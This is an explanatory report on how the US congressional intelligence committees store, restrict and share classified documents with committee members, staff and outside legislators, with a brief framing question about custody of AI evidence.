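# How the US Congressional Intelligence Committees Control Access to Classified Material, and Which Rules Would Suit AI Evidence

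## Classified material, the two committees and their secure rooms

The US Congress oversees the country's intelligence agencies mainly through the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (the House committee) and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (the Senate committee). These committees receive classified documents from the executive branch, keep them in guarded rooms and decide, within limits, who else in Congress may read them. The large majority of representatives and senators are outside members, meaning they do not sit on their own chamber's intelligence committee. They vote on the same intelligence laws and budgets as committee members, but can read the classified documents relevant to those votes only on terms that others set.

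Those terms concern custody, which means physical possession of a document and the power to decide who may see, copy or keep it. Most of the classified information Congress holds comes from the executive branch and can be hard to obtain, according to *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Yet legislators need it to oversee the agencies, appropriate money and write laws.

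A similar question of custody now arises over AI evidence, meaning unpublished test results, incident logs, internal reports or demonstrations that show what an AI system can do or has done. Private companies hold much of this evidence, and much of it is not classified, so the rules for classified documents do not automatically cover it. Several of those rules also depend on features AI evidence may lack, such as an official secrecy level, a clearance system and a government agency that takes responsibility for the document.

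### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The agency that produces or supplies a classified document is its originating agency, and the originating agency sets the level of classification. Executive Order 13526, in force since 2009, defines three levels by the harm that unauthorized disclosure would do to national security:

- Confidential: "damage"
- Secret: "serious damage"
- Top Secret: "exceptionally grave damage"

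The definitions differ only in the degree of harm, which is mostly for the executive branch to judge. Legislators do not always trust its judgment. In March 2026, Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, complained that the agencies too often hide behind overclassification, as quoted in Legis1's *House Intelligence Committee Votes to Unseal 2019 Atkinson Transcripts*.

Some markings, such as "For Official Use Only" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive", restrict how people handle a document without classifying it. The House's security manual treats such information as unclassified, although it may still be unsuitable for public release or for an unencrypted line.

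Some classified information is compartmented, which means that only people approved for a particular subject or program may see it. A person with a Top Secret clearance may therefore be allowed to read one Top Secret document but not another. The best-known category is Sensitive Compartmented Information, which typically concerns intelligence sources and methods. Special access programs restrict access to a single sensitive program in a similar way, and controlled access programs do the same within the intelligence agencies. Congress regularly works with compartmented material. For example, POPVOX's *Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, a public listing of the House committee's meetings, includes a closed hearing in April 2026 on the budget for compartmented programs.

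Need-to-know is a separate test, which readers meet only if their official duties call for the particular information. The Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025) describes it as a need to know "for an official governmental purpose". The phrase is vague, so a good deal depends on who applies it. Under the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, the chair decides which committee staff meet the test for the most restricted programs. In the Senate, the committee and, under its direction, the two parties' staff directors make that decision.

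### What makes a room secure

A secure facility, usually called a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), is a room certified for storing, reading and discussing compartmented material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets the standard in Intelligence Community Directive 705. A separate technical specification covers how to build and run the room. Certification covers the whole room, so a good lock is not enough to qualify an ordinary office.

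House offices may keep classified material in containers approved by the General Services Administration, the government's property agency, or under the constant direct surveillance of an authorized person. But staff must keep Top Secret and special access material in an approved safe or a class-A vault built to Defense Department requirements, with intrusion detection and tighter limits on access. The safe or vault must be inside a certified SCIF.

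Senate rules are similar. They prohibit storing Top Secret or special access material in senators' own offices, or discussing anything above Secret there. Even discussions at Secret or below should take place elsewhere if a secure location is available. The rules also prohibit using open phone lines or personal computers for any classified information. In both chambers, legislators who want to read the most sensitive documents therefore have to go where those documents are kept.

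The House committee's secure room is usually HVC-304, a suite in the Capitol complex where it holds most of its closed hearings, according to POPVOX's listing. Both committees' rules require at least one Capitol Police officer at the entrance at all times, and everyone who enters must identify themselves. The Senate committee keeps its classified documents in security containers in its own SCIF.

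### Access by office and access by clearance

Members of Congress read classified material by virtue of their elected office, without a security clearance or background investigation. The Senate committee's rules mention this only in passing, in a requirement that recipients of classified information have the appropriate clearance "or have access to the information by virtue of their office". Members are exempt only from the clearance requirement. They must still have a need to know, and the committee still decides which documents to show to whom.

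Staff generally need a clearance at the right level and must sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see anything classified. The chair of a committee decides which of its staff jobs require a clearance and submits the request. The House committee makes job offers conditional on any applicable background investigation and on a finding by the chair, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, that the candidate meets the clearance requirements. It can also hire a few people for purely unclassified work, but must keep them away from classified information. The Senate committee has no such exception and may not retain anyone who lacks the appropriate clearances.

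A legislator's personal staff, who work for one member and not for a committee, face tighter limits. A representative may have no more than two cleared aides, and neither may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. An aide shared with a committee counts as personal staff and cannot have that access either. House staff cannot get interim clearances, so a new aide has to wait for the full process. The House will not process clearance requests in the last year of a retiring member's term.

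Senators have a basic allowance of two cleared aides, as in the House, but each may add one cleared fellow or detailee from the executive branch and one cleared system administrator. Senators on certain panels, including Armed Services and Foreign Relations, get one more aide, and the majority or minority leader can waive the limits. The Congressional Research Service lists no Senate equivalent of the House bar on compartmented clearances for members' aides.

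Because of the House restriction, a representative outside the House committee may get permission to read a compartmented document but have no personal aide who can lawfully read it. Any expert help has to come from cleared committee staff or from the agency that owns the document.

### The House oath and the Senate's lack of one

Every representative, officer and employee of the House takes a secrecy oath once in each two-year Congress, before having access to any classified information. They swear or affirm not to disclose classified information they receive in their House service, except as the House authorizes or its rules allow.

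The practice began in the House committee. According to the 2011 edition of the Congressional Research Service guide, the committee added an oath to its internal rules during the 102nd Congress (1991 to 1993), after attempts to put one into law had failed. In 1993 some legislators tried and failed to require an oath of all members and employees of both chambers who sought classified information. The House then adopted its own chamber-wide requirement, beginning with the 104th Congress, which opened in 1995.

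The House committee has kept its separate oath, so its members are bound by two oaths. The committee's oath is slightly broader because it covers causing a disclosure as well as making one. It also names the committee, alongside the full House, as a body that can authorize release.

Senators take no secrecy oath to the Senate or any of its committees. But all cleared Senate staff sign nondisclosure agreements, and the Senate committee's staff must also agree, in writing and under oath, to be bound by Senate rules.

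This difference between the chambers is smaller than it may appear. The Senate committee's rules forbid its members to disclose classified information outside the committee except in specified circumstances, and a breach is grounds for referral to the Senate's ethics committee. When the Senate committee gives classified material to an outside senator, it must also tell that senator of the duty to protect it. The House Ethics Committee has comparable authority to investigate certain unauthorized disclosures by representatives.

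An aide who mishandles a classified document can lose their clearance and their job. Legislators don't hold clearances, so disciplining them depends largely on whether their colleagues choose to act.

### The layers of rules

Federal statute, each chamber's rules and resolutions, the committees' published rules and several security manuals all govern how the two committees handle classified material. According to the Congressional Research Service, so do custom and informal agreements between legislators and executive officials.

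Statute mainly governs what the executive branch must tell Congress. The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, contains the central provisions on reporting intelligence activities. The executive branch usually notifies the two intelligence committees, but for some covert actions the law allows it to notify only the Gang of Eight: the four party leaders of the two chambers, the chair and ranking minority member of the House committee, and the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate committee.

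Each chamber created its committee by resolution and set the committee's powers. The Senate created its committee in 1976 through Senate Resolution 400, which still governs the disclosure of classified information the committee holds. The House followed in July 1977, and the provisions on its committee are now in clause 11 of House Rule X. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2025) describes its task as overseeing all aspects of the intelligence community on behalf of the American people.

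Within these limits, the committees write their own rules, which contain most of the detail on who may read what. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* explains that House committees adopt their rules at the start of each Congress and may amend them at any time. The House intelligence committee adopted its current rules by voice vote on 7 February 2025, and the text appears in the Congressional Record's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence for the 119th Congress* (2025). The Senate committee's rules carry over from one Congress to the next unless the committee changes them.

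Some clauses of the House committee's 2025 rules may be out of date. An amendment to the rules was on the committee's agenda in March 2026. Legis1 reported that the committee adopted it on 24 March, but did not give the wording.

Security manuals turn the rules into daily procedure. The Senate set up the Office of Senate Security in 1987, and the House set up the Office of House Security in 2005. Both handle staff clearances, set standards for storing classified material and look into suspected breaches by employees. The Senate office issued its first manual in 1988 and last revised it in November 2020. The House still had no official manual in 2011, when the Congressional Research Service noted that committees and individual offices had long set their own requirements. The current House manual is a revision from October 2017. The Senate manual's requirements are "binding upon all employees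 of the Senate", while the House manual describes its contents as "recommendations", although parts of it, such as the SCIF requirement, are worded as mandatory.

The House committee also has its own Security Policy Manual, which is not public. The committee's security director maintains it, all members and staff must follow it, and the chair may change it at any time in consultation with the ranking minority member. Members from outside the committee who are approved to read its documents receive the portions of the manual that apply to them, and must sign an agreement to comply before they see any documents.

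Outsiders therefore cannot check part of the House committee's practice. The published rules require people to examine classified information "in an appropriately secure manner" but do not define the phrase. The unpublished manual or office habit determines, for instance, whether a staff member sits with the reader and how long the reader may spend with a document.

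## How committee members and staff read classified material

Members of the two intelligence committees can read almost everything their own committee holds, but normally only in the committee's offices. Staff see less, depending on their clearances and on what the committees' leaders think they need. The two committees' rules are similar on most practical points. The biggest difference is that the House chair can agree to narrow a member's access when the executive branch asks, while the Senate committee's rules give its chairman no such power.

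The March 2026 amendment may have changed some of the House rules, whose February 2025 text is in the Congressional Record.

### From arrival to the safe

Rule 12 of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence authorizes the committee's staff to accept classified documents on its behalf. If a source submits a document "on an exclusive basis", a phrase the rule does not define, the committee receives it as executive session material. This is information that a committee receives in closed session, or treats as if it had, and that its members may not disclose. Under the committee's rules, the duty of secrecy is the same whatever the source, so a classified paper from a whistleblower gets the same protection as one from the Central Intelligence Agency.

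Each committee keeps a registry, a numbered list of the classified documents it holds. The House registry also briefly describes each document's contents. The House committee's staff director picks one employee to maintain the registry, and all committee members and staff may consult it. In the Senate, the staff director is responsible for the registry, and any committee member may consult it.

The Senate registry covers all classified material in the committee's possession, while the House rule requires entries only for material that the executive branch provided and the committee still has. The House rule therefore doesn't require an entry for a document that an agency shows to members and then takes away. This matters because members can only ask for documents they know about, and the registry is their main way to find out what has arrived without relying on the chair to tell them.

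The House committee must store classified information in approved locations, separately from other papers. Visitors to its offices must identify themselves to a member or employee as well as to the police officer at the door. In both committees, a security director runs these arrangements. The Senate committee's security director works under the staff directors of both parties, while the House committee's security director works under a single staff director. The House committee's chair has final authority over staff on security matters.

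Rule 12 bans removing classified information from the House committee's offices except "in furtherance of official Committee business". This broad exception could cover a hearing in another building or a meeting at an agency. The published text requires "appropriate security procedures" but does not specify who must approve the removal or when the document must be returned. Under the House's general storage standards, though, a member who takes a Top Secret document to a meeting should not leave it overnight in an ordinary office.

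The Senate committee's Rule 9.2, as printed in the Congressional Record, bans copying classified documents as well as removing them, except when committee business requires it. Anyone who takes a document out under that exception must return it to the committee's secure facility for overnight storage. House Rule 12 has no overnight deadline and does not mention copying.

The Senate rules also create a category called "committee sensitive". It covers information about the committee's confidential business that was presented or discussed in a closed session, contains the committee's own work product, or has been designated committee sensitive by the chairman and vice chairman. The two staff directors can make that designation on their behalf. The committee handles classified information in this category like any other classified document. It must store unclassified information in a way that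 prevents unauthorized disclosure, but the rule does not require a secure facility.

### Which documents members may see

Senate Rule 9.4 gives every senator on the committee access "at all times" to everything the committee receives, whatever the source. The rule has no exceptions, so a new member has the same right to a document as the chairman.

House Rule 13(B) starts from the same principle. All members of the committee have access to all classified material the committee receives from any source. The rule then makes two exceptions. One is for limits set under the Gang of Eight provision of the National Security Act. The other allows the chair to restrict access at the executive branch's request, as follows:

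1. The executive branch asks, in writing, to limit access to certain classified information.
2. The request must be in accordance with "existing law or policy".
3. The chair consults the ranking minority member.
4. The chair may then agree to restrict access for members, staff or both.

The ranking minority member has a right to be heard but cannot veto a restriction, and the committee does not vote on it. The rule sets no time limit on a restriction and does not require the chair to notify the members who lose access. The phrase "law or policy" is also loose, because it could be read to include a policy that the requesting agency wrote itself, and then the second condition would exclude very little.

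The chair has more power over access under Rule 13(B) than over access to much older records. When House committee records go to the National Archives, the chair can withhold a record that would otherwise be open to the public, but must notify the ranking minority member. Any committee member can then force a decision by the full committee with a written request. Rule 13(B) gives no such appeal to a member who is denied access to a document in the committee's safe.

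Under the published rules, members in that position should still be able to see that a restricted document exists and roughly what it is about, because neither Rule 12 nor Rule 13 exempts restricted documents from the registry. A majority of the committee could also amend or waive the rule with 48 hours' written notice, but that is realistic only if some of the chair's own party support it.

The House clause may make an agency more willing to hand over a sensitive document by letting it ask for restricted circulation, and the chair is free to refuse. The weakness is that the chair both receives and decides the request, and need not explain the decision to the rest of the committee. The published rule does not require the committee to disclose how often chairs agree, so outsiders cannot tell whether these restrictions are rare or routine.

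The Senate's stronger guarantee applies only to material the committee has received. An agency that does not want every committee member to read a document can decline to send it. Senate rules also require that members have a reasonable opportunity to examine everything relevant the committee has obtained before it decides what to do with any testimony or papers. Staff must brief members before meetings and, if a member asks, include a list of all the pertinent papers, so a senator can find out what there is to read without searching the registry.

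### Briefings for eight leaders or four

Some information reaches only a few of the people on the two committees. The Congressional Research Service describes three levels of notification:

| Who is told | Basis | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Both intelligence committees in full | The usual practice | Intelligence activities, including covert actions |
| The Gang of Eight | Statute: 50 U.S.C. 3093(c)(2) | Some covert actions |
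| The "Four Corners": the top two members of each intelligence committee | Custom | Particularly sensitive activities other than covert actions |

The executive branch may bypass the full committees if a situation is urgent, extraordinary circumstances affect the country's vital interests, or the information is extremely sensitive. The executive branch itself decides whether any of these conditions applies, even though the committees exist to oversee the activities involved.

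Gang of Eight notifications include presidential findings, the president's formal decisions to authorize covert actions. House Rule 13(B) cites the statute by section number, so the rules give House committee members no right to see a document covered by a Gang of Eight restriction. Unlike the exception for written requests, this one does not require the chair's consent.

Senate Rule 9.4, which gives members access at all times to material the committee has "received", does not mention the statute. The two are compatible if a notice to eight individual leaders does not count as material the committee has received. Most members would then have no right to see the notice. The Senate rules require the staff director to ensure that the committee considers covert action programs at least once a quarter, but they do not specify how that review handles a program only the leaders know about.

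The Four Corners briefing, also known as the Gang of Four, is a custom with no basis in statute. The executive branch uses it for activities whose disclosure might reveal intelligence sources and methods, and sometimes for more routine but still sensitive matters. In certain cases it may still satisfy the legal duty to report to the committees. An agency could then meet that duty by telling four people, two from each chamber, and no rule specifies when their colleagues must be told.

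House Rule 13(B) makes no exception for Four Corners briefings. If an agency left a document with the committee after one, the committee's other members would have a right to read it unless the chair had agreed to a written request to restrict it. An oral briefing leaves no document to read, so the other members' access to the information can depend as much on how the agency delivers it as on the access rule.

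### What staff may read

Committee members rely heavily on staff to find and explain documents. The House bars all representatives' personal aides from holding compartmented clearances, including the aides of intelligence committee members, so a committee member who wants help with a compartmented document must ask the committee's own staff.

Under House Rule 13(C), a clearance alone does not give staff access to controlled access programs, special access programs and "similarly restricted classified information". They have access only on a strict need-to-know basis, as determined by the chair, who consults the ranking minority member "when applicable" and can delegate the decisions to the staff director. The rule does not specify when consultation applies.

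This gives the chair considerable control over what the minority's staff can read. The ranking minority member hires, supervises and can dismiss the minority's employees, but Rule 16 puts all committee staff under the chair's direction on security and the non-disclosure of classified information. A chair could therefore decide that none of the minority's experts needs to know about a particular program, even one the ranking minority member knows about.

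The Senate committee applies the need-to-know test to staff access to all classified information, not only the most restricted programs. This is stricter on paper than the House rule, but the two parties' staff directors share control of the test. The minority staff director and minority counsel also have access to everything in the committee's files, so the minority has at least two employees who can read whatever the majority's staff can read.

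The Senate chairman and vice chairman approve staff appointments jointly, or either can ask for a committee vote. Under the Senate rules, staff work "for the Committee as a whole" and must help the minority express its views as fully as the majority does. In the House, each party largely hires its own staff.

Both committees' definitions of staff include outside experts working as consultants or contractors, and the House definition also names employees on loan from government agencies. The Senate committee must rely on full-time employees as far as practicable. It also has an audit unit, whose leading staff must be qualified under accepted auditing standards. The unit can take on only projects that both the chairman and vice chairman have authorized.

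According to the Congressional Research Service, cleared staff in both chambers attend a security briefing before they first see classified material, then annual refreshers and briefings on counterintelligence and foreign travel. House penalties for a breach range from a written reprimand to the loss of a clearance and dismissal. The Senate's security office can refer an intentional violation to the ethics committee, the Justice Department or both. Both intelligence committees require current and former staff to report any request to testify about what they learned on the job.

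### What readers may discuss afterwards

House Rule 15 restricts what members and staff can say about what they have read or heard. It covers the classified substance of the committee's work and any classified information the committee receives. It also covers everything the committee receives in executive session, "whether classified or not", and the substance of any closed event, including other members' questions. The restrictions continue after a person leaves the committee.

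The protection can therefore cover material that has no official secrecy marking. If the committee received an unclassified company report in executive session, Rule 15 would apply to it, and members could not describe it in public without authorization.

The rule allows discussion with certain people outside the committee:

- members of the Senate intelligence committee and cleared staff designated by its chairman
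- the leaders of the two chambers' appropriations committees, and of the House defense appropriations subcommittee, with designated cleared staff
- the leaders of the two armed services committees and designated cleared staff, on defense-related intelligence
- the leaders of other House appropriations subcommittees, as far as necessary to pass a bill that funds or authorizes a particular agency or program

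Ordinary members from outside the committee are not on the list and must apply to the committee for access. In consultation with the ranking minority member, the chair can also let an agency review the transcript of a hearing or briefing where it was represented, or give an agency's inspector general material relevant to an investigation.

A committee can keep its own records closed for years. Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general of the intelligence community, testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 19 September and 4 October 2019 about a whistleblower complaint that led to President Trump's first impeachment. The committee did not release the transcripts until 13 April 2026, according to its *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson* (2026). Most of the delay came before the committee voted for release on 24 March 2026.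 The Office of the Director of National Intelligence returned the declassified versions on 10 April, after a security review of less than three weeks.

### Taking notes

The committees' published rules regulate who controls notes on classified material and where the notes may go. They contain no blanket ban on note-taking by members of either committee.

Under Senate Rule 9.10, which covers closed meetings, the security director "may require that notes taken at such meetings by any person in attendance" go back to the committee's secure storage area when the meeting ends. The rule is mainly about attendance by people from outside the committee, but "any person" is broad enough to include senators on the committee. An agency or office that wants its notes afterwards can get them only under the committee's security procedures.

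Rule 9.10 does not cover a senator reading alone in the committee's offices. The closest rule for that case is 9.2, which limits copying and removal. Writing out a page of a classified document word for word could well count as copying it. Noting a question for the next hearing probably would not, but notes that repeat classified facts need the same protection as the document.

The House committee's published rules set no general limit on notes by its own members. Under Rule 15(D), however, "any records or notes taken by any person" remain committee material if they record anything the rules protect from disclosure, including the substance of a closed hearing. Nobody may disclose these notes publicly without the committee's authorization, so a former member could not quote them in a memoir without it, even if the passage contained nothing classified.

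Rule 15(D) does not specify where members must keep such notes, but the ban on removing classified information from the committee's offices covers classified notes. A member can presumably write them, but must leave them in the committee's storage unless official business requires taking them out. The rules are stricter for outside members, whose notes stay in the committee's possession unless the committee votes to let those members store them elsewhere. This stricter rule may be one source of the belief that notes are banned entirely.

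The House committee's unpublished Security Policy Manual could add further limits, such as requiring members to use numbered notebooks that stay in a safe or prohibiting notes on certain programs. The executive branch could also ask for a no-notes condition when it seeks to restrict a document under Rule 13(B). The chair could presumably agree to that, since the chair can agree to withhold the document entirely. None of these limits would appear in the published rules, so the absence of a ban there does not mean members are always free to take notes.

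### The 2026 amendment and the 2027 rules

There is little public information about the March 2026 amendment. POPVOX lists "Amendment to Committee Rules" as the first agenda item, ahead of the Atkinson transcripts, though it lists the meeting under 19 March. The House Intelligence Committee dates it to 24 March and confirms the vote on the transcripts, but its announcement does not mention the amendment. The report that the amendment passed comes from Legis1, which counted three recorded votes on the two items.

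Legis1 also suggested that the amendment may affect how the committee authorizes future transcript releases. If so, it would affect disclosure more than members' access under Rule 13(B). But this is a guess without the amendment's wording, and the amendment could have changed any of the House rules on access, storage or notes.

The committee's procedures should make the change easier to trace. The 2025 rules require the chair to post recorded votes on the committee's website within two business days, with an unclassified description of each proposal and the names of those who voted for and against it. But the description might be only a single line, which may not be enough to show what the new text requires.

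The House committee will have to adopt a new set of rules to replace the amended ones after the next Congress begins in January 2027, which can take a few weeks. The Congressional Record's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence for the 118th Congress* (2023) shows that the committee adopted its previous set in February, as it did the current one.

Control of the House is also about to change. Jim Himes, the committee's ranking Democrat, is in line to become chair after the party's midterm victory, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Under the 2025 text of Rule 13(B), the chair decides whether to grant an executive branch request to restrict a document, and only has to consult Himes. If the new committee keeps the rule as it was, Himes will decide these requests as chair.

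The Senate committee has no such deadline, because its rules stay in force under Rule 14.2 until the committee changes them. It can change them at any time with 48 hours' written notice to its members.

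## How other legislators apply to read committee documents

Representatives who aren't on the House Intelligence Committee have no right to read its classified documents, but the committee must consider their requests. Under House Rule 14, an ordinary representative usually needs a committee vote to get access. The Senate committee's looser rules let its members share most documents with other senators without asking permission. The House Armed Services Committee, which has its own classified documents, presumes that any representative with a need to know should get access.

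### The written request and the vote

Under the February 2025 text of Rule 14(C), an outside member who wants to read a document or attend a closed hearing must apply in writing. The member must justify the request "with specificity" and explain the need for access. This can be hard because only the committee's members and staff can consult its registry, so an outside member may have to explain why they need a document without knowing its title or subject.

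Before acting on the request, the committee must consult the Director of National Intelligence and any other officials the chair considers necessary. The rule gives the Director no veto, but no deadline for replying either. The committee must also consider four factors:

- how sensitive the information is for national defense or confidential foreign relations
- how likely it is that someone will disclose it, directly or indirectly
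- the member's "jurisdictional interest", which presumably means whether the subject falls within their committee work
- any other concerns, "constitutional or otherwise", that may affect the public interest

The rule does not rank these factors. The third favors members whose committees deal with the subject, even though every representative votes on intelligence bills. The fourth is broad enough to support either granting or denying access. For example, a member could argue that the constitutional duty to vote on a bill is itself a reason for access.

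The committee then decides by record vote. It can approve all or part of the request, deny it, provide the information in a different form (such as a summary), or make it available to every member of the House. One-third of the committee is enough for a quorum. The committee must post record votes online, with no exception for access requests, so the public should be able to see how each member voted.

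The 2025 text requires a committee vote the first time an ordinary member asks for a document. The Congressional Research Service's description, in which the chair grants access in consultation with the ranking minority member, is accurate for the leaders of other committees but omits this vote.

### Routes that avoid a vote

The chair, in consultation with the ranking minority member, can give access to the top two members of any other House committee, along with one cleared aide from each party's committee staff. The chair must first weigh the same four factors and consult the Director of National Intelligence.

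Under separate clauses, the chair can admit the leaders of the Armed Services Committee and of the defense appropriations subcommittee to closed hearings and briefings without applying the four factors or consulting the Director. The chair can also show them documents in connection with those sessions. For all these leaders, the chair can demand reciprocal access to their panel's classified sessions, so the committees can trade access.

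Requests from ordinary members don't always need a new committee vote. If the committee has already voted to give one outside member access to certain information, the chair and ranking minority member can jointly approve or refuse later requests for the same information in the same Congress. If they disagree, the request goes to the full committee. This procedure gives the ranking minority member an equal say, while most of Rule 14 offers only consultation.

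A member who disagrees with a decision can notify the committee in writing. The committee must then hold another record vote on what further action to take, "if any". This is a request for reconsideration more than an appeal, because the same committee decides again and the rule provides no further step.

In the 2025 rules, the clauses on the shortcut and on reconsideration cite the wrong paragraph. Both refer to the request procedure as "(A)(2)", its number in the 2023 rules, but (A)(2) now covers reciprocity with the defense appropriators. The intended meaning is clear enough, though a reluctant chair could try to exploit the error.

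### Special programs and executive branch limits

When the committee shares anything under Rule 14(C), it should take "all necessary steps" to exclude information about controlled access programs, special access programs and "similarly restricted" material, a category the rule does not define. The exclusion applies to ordinary outside members and most committee leaders, but not to the Armed Services leaders or defense appropriators, who have their own clauses. An outside member who asks for a report on a special access program should therefore expect a refusal or a version with pages missing.

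The executive branch can also ask in writing to limit outside members' access, and the chair can agree without a vote, as with requests to limit the access of the committee's own members. The rule does not specify whether the request must come before the committee votes, so a chair might be able to restrict access the committee has just approved.

An outside member's one other option is to work through an ally on the committee. Any committee member can ask the committee to bring a matter to the whole House's attention, and the committee must then meet to consider it. If the committee agrees, it can request a closed session of the House. The special-program exclusion does not apply to this route, although the committee must still protect intelligence sources and methods.

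### After the committee approves a request

The member must first sign an agreement to follow the committee's security rules, and the committee keeps the agreement on file. The staff director can impose further protective measures with the authority of the chair or the committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee also decides whether the member may bring cleared staff or take notes.

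If the member may take notes, the committee keeps them under Rule 14(G), which doesn't give the member a right to come back and consult them. If the committee votes to let the member store notes or documents elsewhere, the security director must first check that the member can store them properly.

The security director also logs each recipient's name, the information provided, and the dates access begins and ends. The log does not necessarily show whether the member read the material.

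When the committee grants a member access to a document from an executive agency, it must notify that agency. The rule sets no deadline and does not require notice before the member reads the document. Notice may still disadvantage the member, because the agency could learn who is interested in its programs.

### An invented request before a vote

Suppose a representative on the Agriculture Committee wants to read a classified report on a surveillance program. The House will vote on Friday the 19th on whether to renew the program, and the representative writes to the House Intelligence Committee on Monday the 8th.

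The legislator's request could fail immediately if the chair has already agreed, at the executive branch's request, to keep the report from members outside the committee. Committee staff might also ask for a more specific justification, since the rule does not establish who decides whether a request is specific enough.

The next step is consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, and a slow reply could use up most of the time available. The committee also has to meet, but the rule requires it to consider the request only at the "earliest practicable opportunity". It holds its regular meeting on the first Thursday of the month, so this month's has passed and the next falls after the House vote. The chair can call an extra meeting but does not have to, and with the normal notice it could take place on Wednesday the 10th at the earliest. If the chair does not call one, committee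 members can request a special meeting.

At the meeting, a majority could refuse the request because the Agriculture Committee has little to do with surveillance. The chair may also be able to postpone the record vote, since the committee's rules let the chair postpone votes on approving a "measure or matter".

Suppose instead that the committee approves the request on Tuesday the 16th, but only for a summary that leaves out a special access program. The representative signs the agreement and reads the summary on Wednesday. If the summary contains compartmented material, the representative's personal aides cannot read it. The committee keeps the representative's notes, so the representative has to rely on memory in Thursday's debate and still cannot disclose what the summary said.

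The representative can file a written objection to the missing pages, and the committee must then vote again. But the rule sets no deadline for this second vote, so it may come after Friday. Delay is probably the easiest way to defeat such a request, because nobody on the committee has to vote against it.

### How the Senate committee shares documents

Under Rule 9.7 of the *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025), the Senate committee's members and staff may share classified information with other senators and Senate staff without prior approval, so senators outside the committee do not have to submit a formal application. Recipients must still meet the usual clearance and need-to-know requirements, and the person sharing the information must be doing routine legislative or oversight work for the committee.

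The Senate committee's published rules require no vote, no consultation with the Director of National Intelligence and no notice to the originating agency. Unlike the House rules, they have no exclusion for special programs. But they give outside senators no right to a decision, so a senator who cannot find a willing colleague on the committee has no procedure for making it consider a request.

Senate Resolution 400, as printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual*, reserves two seats on the intelligence committee, one for each party, for members of each of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. Each of those four committees therefore has a member from each party who can read the intelligence committee's files, which makes it easier for other senators to find a colleague with access. The resolution also preserves the standing committees'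 authority to get relevant intelligence directly from the agencies.

Rule 9.7 is stricter about one document, the classified annex to the committee's report on the annual intelligence authorization bill. Without special approval, the committee can share it only with the executive branch, the House committee and the Senate Appropriations Committee, and only with people who need it to pass a funding or authorization bill. Other senators vote on the authorization bill too, but to see the annex they need approval from both the chairman and vice chairman, or from the two staff directors acting for them.

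When the committee gives classified material to senators who are not on the committee, Rule 9.5 requires the security director to record what was provided and who received it. The recipients are given spoken or written notice of their duty to protect it. Section 8 of Resolution 400 also requires a record when the committee shares classified information it has decided not to make public, and bars recipients from disclosing that information except in a closed session of the Senate.

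The Senate rules do not require outside senators to sign anything and have no specific clause on notes those senators take while reading a document. The Senate record may be less complete than the House log, because Rule 9.5 applies when the committee makes "material" available, which may not cover one senator telling another about a report.

### The Armed Services Committee's presumption of access

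Rule 20(b) of the House Armed Services Committee's 2025 rules requires the chair to establish procedures against unauthorized disclosure. Those procedures must also "ensure access" for any representative who asks to see classified material and has the appropriate clearance and a need to know. Representatives do not need clearances, so need-to-know is presumably the only real test for them.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Security Procedures* (2015) show how an earlier chair applied the same wording. Members outside the committee wrote to the chair to request specific documents. The chair consulted the ranking minority member and could approve the request, deny it or provide the information in another form. The chair considered sensitivity, jurisdictional interest and other public-interest concerns, but the procedures did not list the likelihood of disclosure as a factor.

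A member who disagreed with the chair's decision could request a record vote of the full committee. Under the intelligence committee's rules, by contrast, an ordinary request starts with a vote. Letting the chair decide first probably made uncontroversial requests faster, since nobody had to wait for a meeting. But the chair could still refuse a request, so the presumption of access was weaker in practice than Rule 20(b) suggests.

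Readers could see the documents only from 8:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, with a cleared committee employee present. They could not make copies, and had to hand over any notes for storage or destruction. These rules applied to the Armed Services Committee's own members as well as to outsiders. Readers also signed a sheet recording when they arrived and left, which the intelligence committee's rules do not require.

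Some of these details may have changed, because the House Armed Services Committee adopted new security procedures on 15 January 2025, according to its *Organizational Meeting for the 119th Congress* (2026).

Any representative may watch the Armed Services Committee's hearings, including closed ones, unless the full House votes to let the committee exclude them (Rule 9(d)). The intelligence committee decides case by case whether to admit outside members to its hearings.

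### What changed between 2007 and 2025

The House Intelligence Committee's rules have become more restrictive in most respects for members who don't sit on it. The table compares the 2007 *Rules of Procedure for the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* with three later versions. The 114th Congress column uses the chairman's draft, so the adopted text may have differed.

| | 110th Congress (2007) | 114th Congress (2015) | 118th Congress (2023) | 119th Congress (2025) |
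|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the request give reasons? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consulting the Director of National Intelligence | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Shortcut for repeat requests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive branch requests to limit outside members' access | No provision | No provision | Chair may agree | Chair may agree |
| Exclusion of special programs | No | No | No | Yes |
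| Outside members' notes | No specific rule | Committee material, with no storage rule | Stored by the committee | Stored by the committee |
| What the log records | Document, recipient and reasons | Document, recipient and reasons | Information, recipient and dates | Information, recipient and dates |
| Notice to the originating agency | Optional, before sharing | Optional, before sharing | Required, no set time | Required, no set time |

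The 2007 rules and the 2015 draft required the security director to ensure that an outside member who received classified material could store it properly. This suggests that documents could leave the committee's offices once the committee had approved access. By 2023, letting an outside member store documents or notes required a separate record vote.

The log also now records dates, which makes it easier to trace who had access to a document before a leak. But it no longer has to include the committee's reasons for sharing a document, so a later chair may not be able to tell why the committee granted an earlier request.

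The 2015 draft also allowed the chair to let members outside the committee read some material without a committee vote. The agency had to specify in writing that it was supplying the material partly for those members to review, and the chair had to consult the ranking minority member first. The current rules no longer include this route, though Rule 12 still refers to information that a source submits "on an exclusive basis".

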